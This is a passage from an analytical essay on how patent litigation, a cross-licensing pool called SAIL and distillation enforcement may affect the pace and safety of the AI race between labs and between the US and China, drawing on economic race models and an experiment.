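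Gan's formula can also be used to compare the effects of a larger prize and fewer rivals. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half in the main case). For three labs, the threshold is 8.3% in the main case. For two labs, it could not exceed 8.0% even if the prize were everything at stake, so two labs would race less hard than three do in the main case, however valuable the prize.

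The answer changes if enforcement makes being first more decisive. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If patents raised that to about 4.7, two labs would race as hard as three. A patent that shut rivals out might do this, but one they could design around or license would not. American courts have granted most of the injunctions sought by patent owners other than non-practicing entities, so a leading developer could in principle shut out a rival by suing. However, a judge might hesitate to take a widely used model off the market.

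Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals who would read what they publish. SAIL falls far short of full disclosure because its members may use one another's patented methods but don't have to explain their unpublished ones.

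Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) asked when two firms would slow down without being forced to. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high they can hold their capabilities near the level that safety research can handle. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats builds a longer lead before the other responds. Patent applications are published too late to help with this, but outside access to unreleased models could help.

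People behave somewhat like the firms in these models. In an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants weren't running AI companies, but the result suggests that enforcement could make a race less safe if it sets some developers back without forcing them out of the race.

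### American and Chinese developers

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that attempts to slow AI would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies. Patent suits have the same bias, because they have mostly targeted American companies and barely reach Chinese ones.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If patent suits cut that lead by two months, both American and Chinese developers might speed up. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-stage race in which the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up.

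In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning, and it gains more when the two are close. With illustrative settings, a country that races alone raises its chance from 50% to 73% if the two are level, from 88% to 95% if it has a comfortable lead, and from 12% to 27% if it is equally far behind. Shrinking the American lead would therefore give both Washington and Beijing more to gain from racing.

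A large lead doesn't necessarily slow the race, either. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed that a follower with no hope of jumping ahead gives up, which lets the leader relax. But China is unlikely to give up, judging by how its companies have responded to export controls.

Enforcement against distillation has the opposite effect from patent suits. It mostly restricts Chinese developers, so it should widen the gap between them and American developers. An American leader could then be more cautious, but Chinese developers that fell further behind might take more risks, as the lagging players in the experiment did.

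Either way, patents are a small part of the rivalry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the two countries would leave less time and money for safety, make cooperation on safety research harder, and encourage secrecy. A race driven by fears about national power could have all those effects even if no one sued over patents.

People judge SAIL differently depending on which outcome they fear. Think tank analyst Daniel Castro told Scherer that without something like it, American companies could spend much of their time suing each other while their Chinese competitors might not. On this view, SAIL protects the American lead. The Shared AI License Foundation says that efficient access to patents accelerates AI development, which someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could take as an argument against SAIL.

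Both views probably overstate SAIL's effect on speed. The leading developers weren't suing each other over their models before it existed, so the license mainly removed the risk of lawsuits rather than an existing obstacle. Development can also speed up without the race intensifying. If cheaper access to patents lets every member finish its work sooner, none of them has to cut safety work for fear of falling behind.

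### Evidence from AI developers

No published study appears to have measured whether patents change how fast AI developers work, and no leading developer appears to have said publicly that a patent suit delayed a model or made the company hurry. Castro told Scherer that Anthropic might see licensing as one of the "throttle points" on its progress, but he offered this only as something he "would suspect." Anthropic helped found SAIL, which shows only that it considered patents worth a small annual fee and some legal work.

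The developers' public arguments about speed concern their rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace at the frontier, and the heads of other leading companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh describe the obstacle to slowing down as the fear that a competitor would press ahead. Later that month, five AI developers and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed.

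The gap between open-weight and closed models stayed at roughly three months while patent suits against AI companies multiplied. That is only weak evidence that the suits had little effect, because the gap would also stay the same if all developers sped up or slowed down together. Comparing how often SAIL's members and outsiders release models would be a more direct test, but SAIL is only eight months old, and Google and OpenAI differ from Anthropic and Meta in many ways besides their patent licenses.
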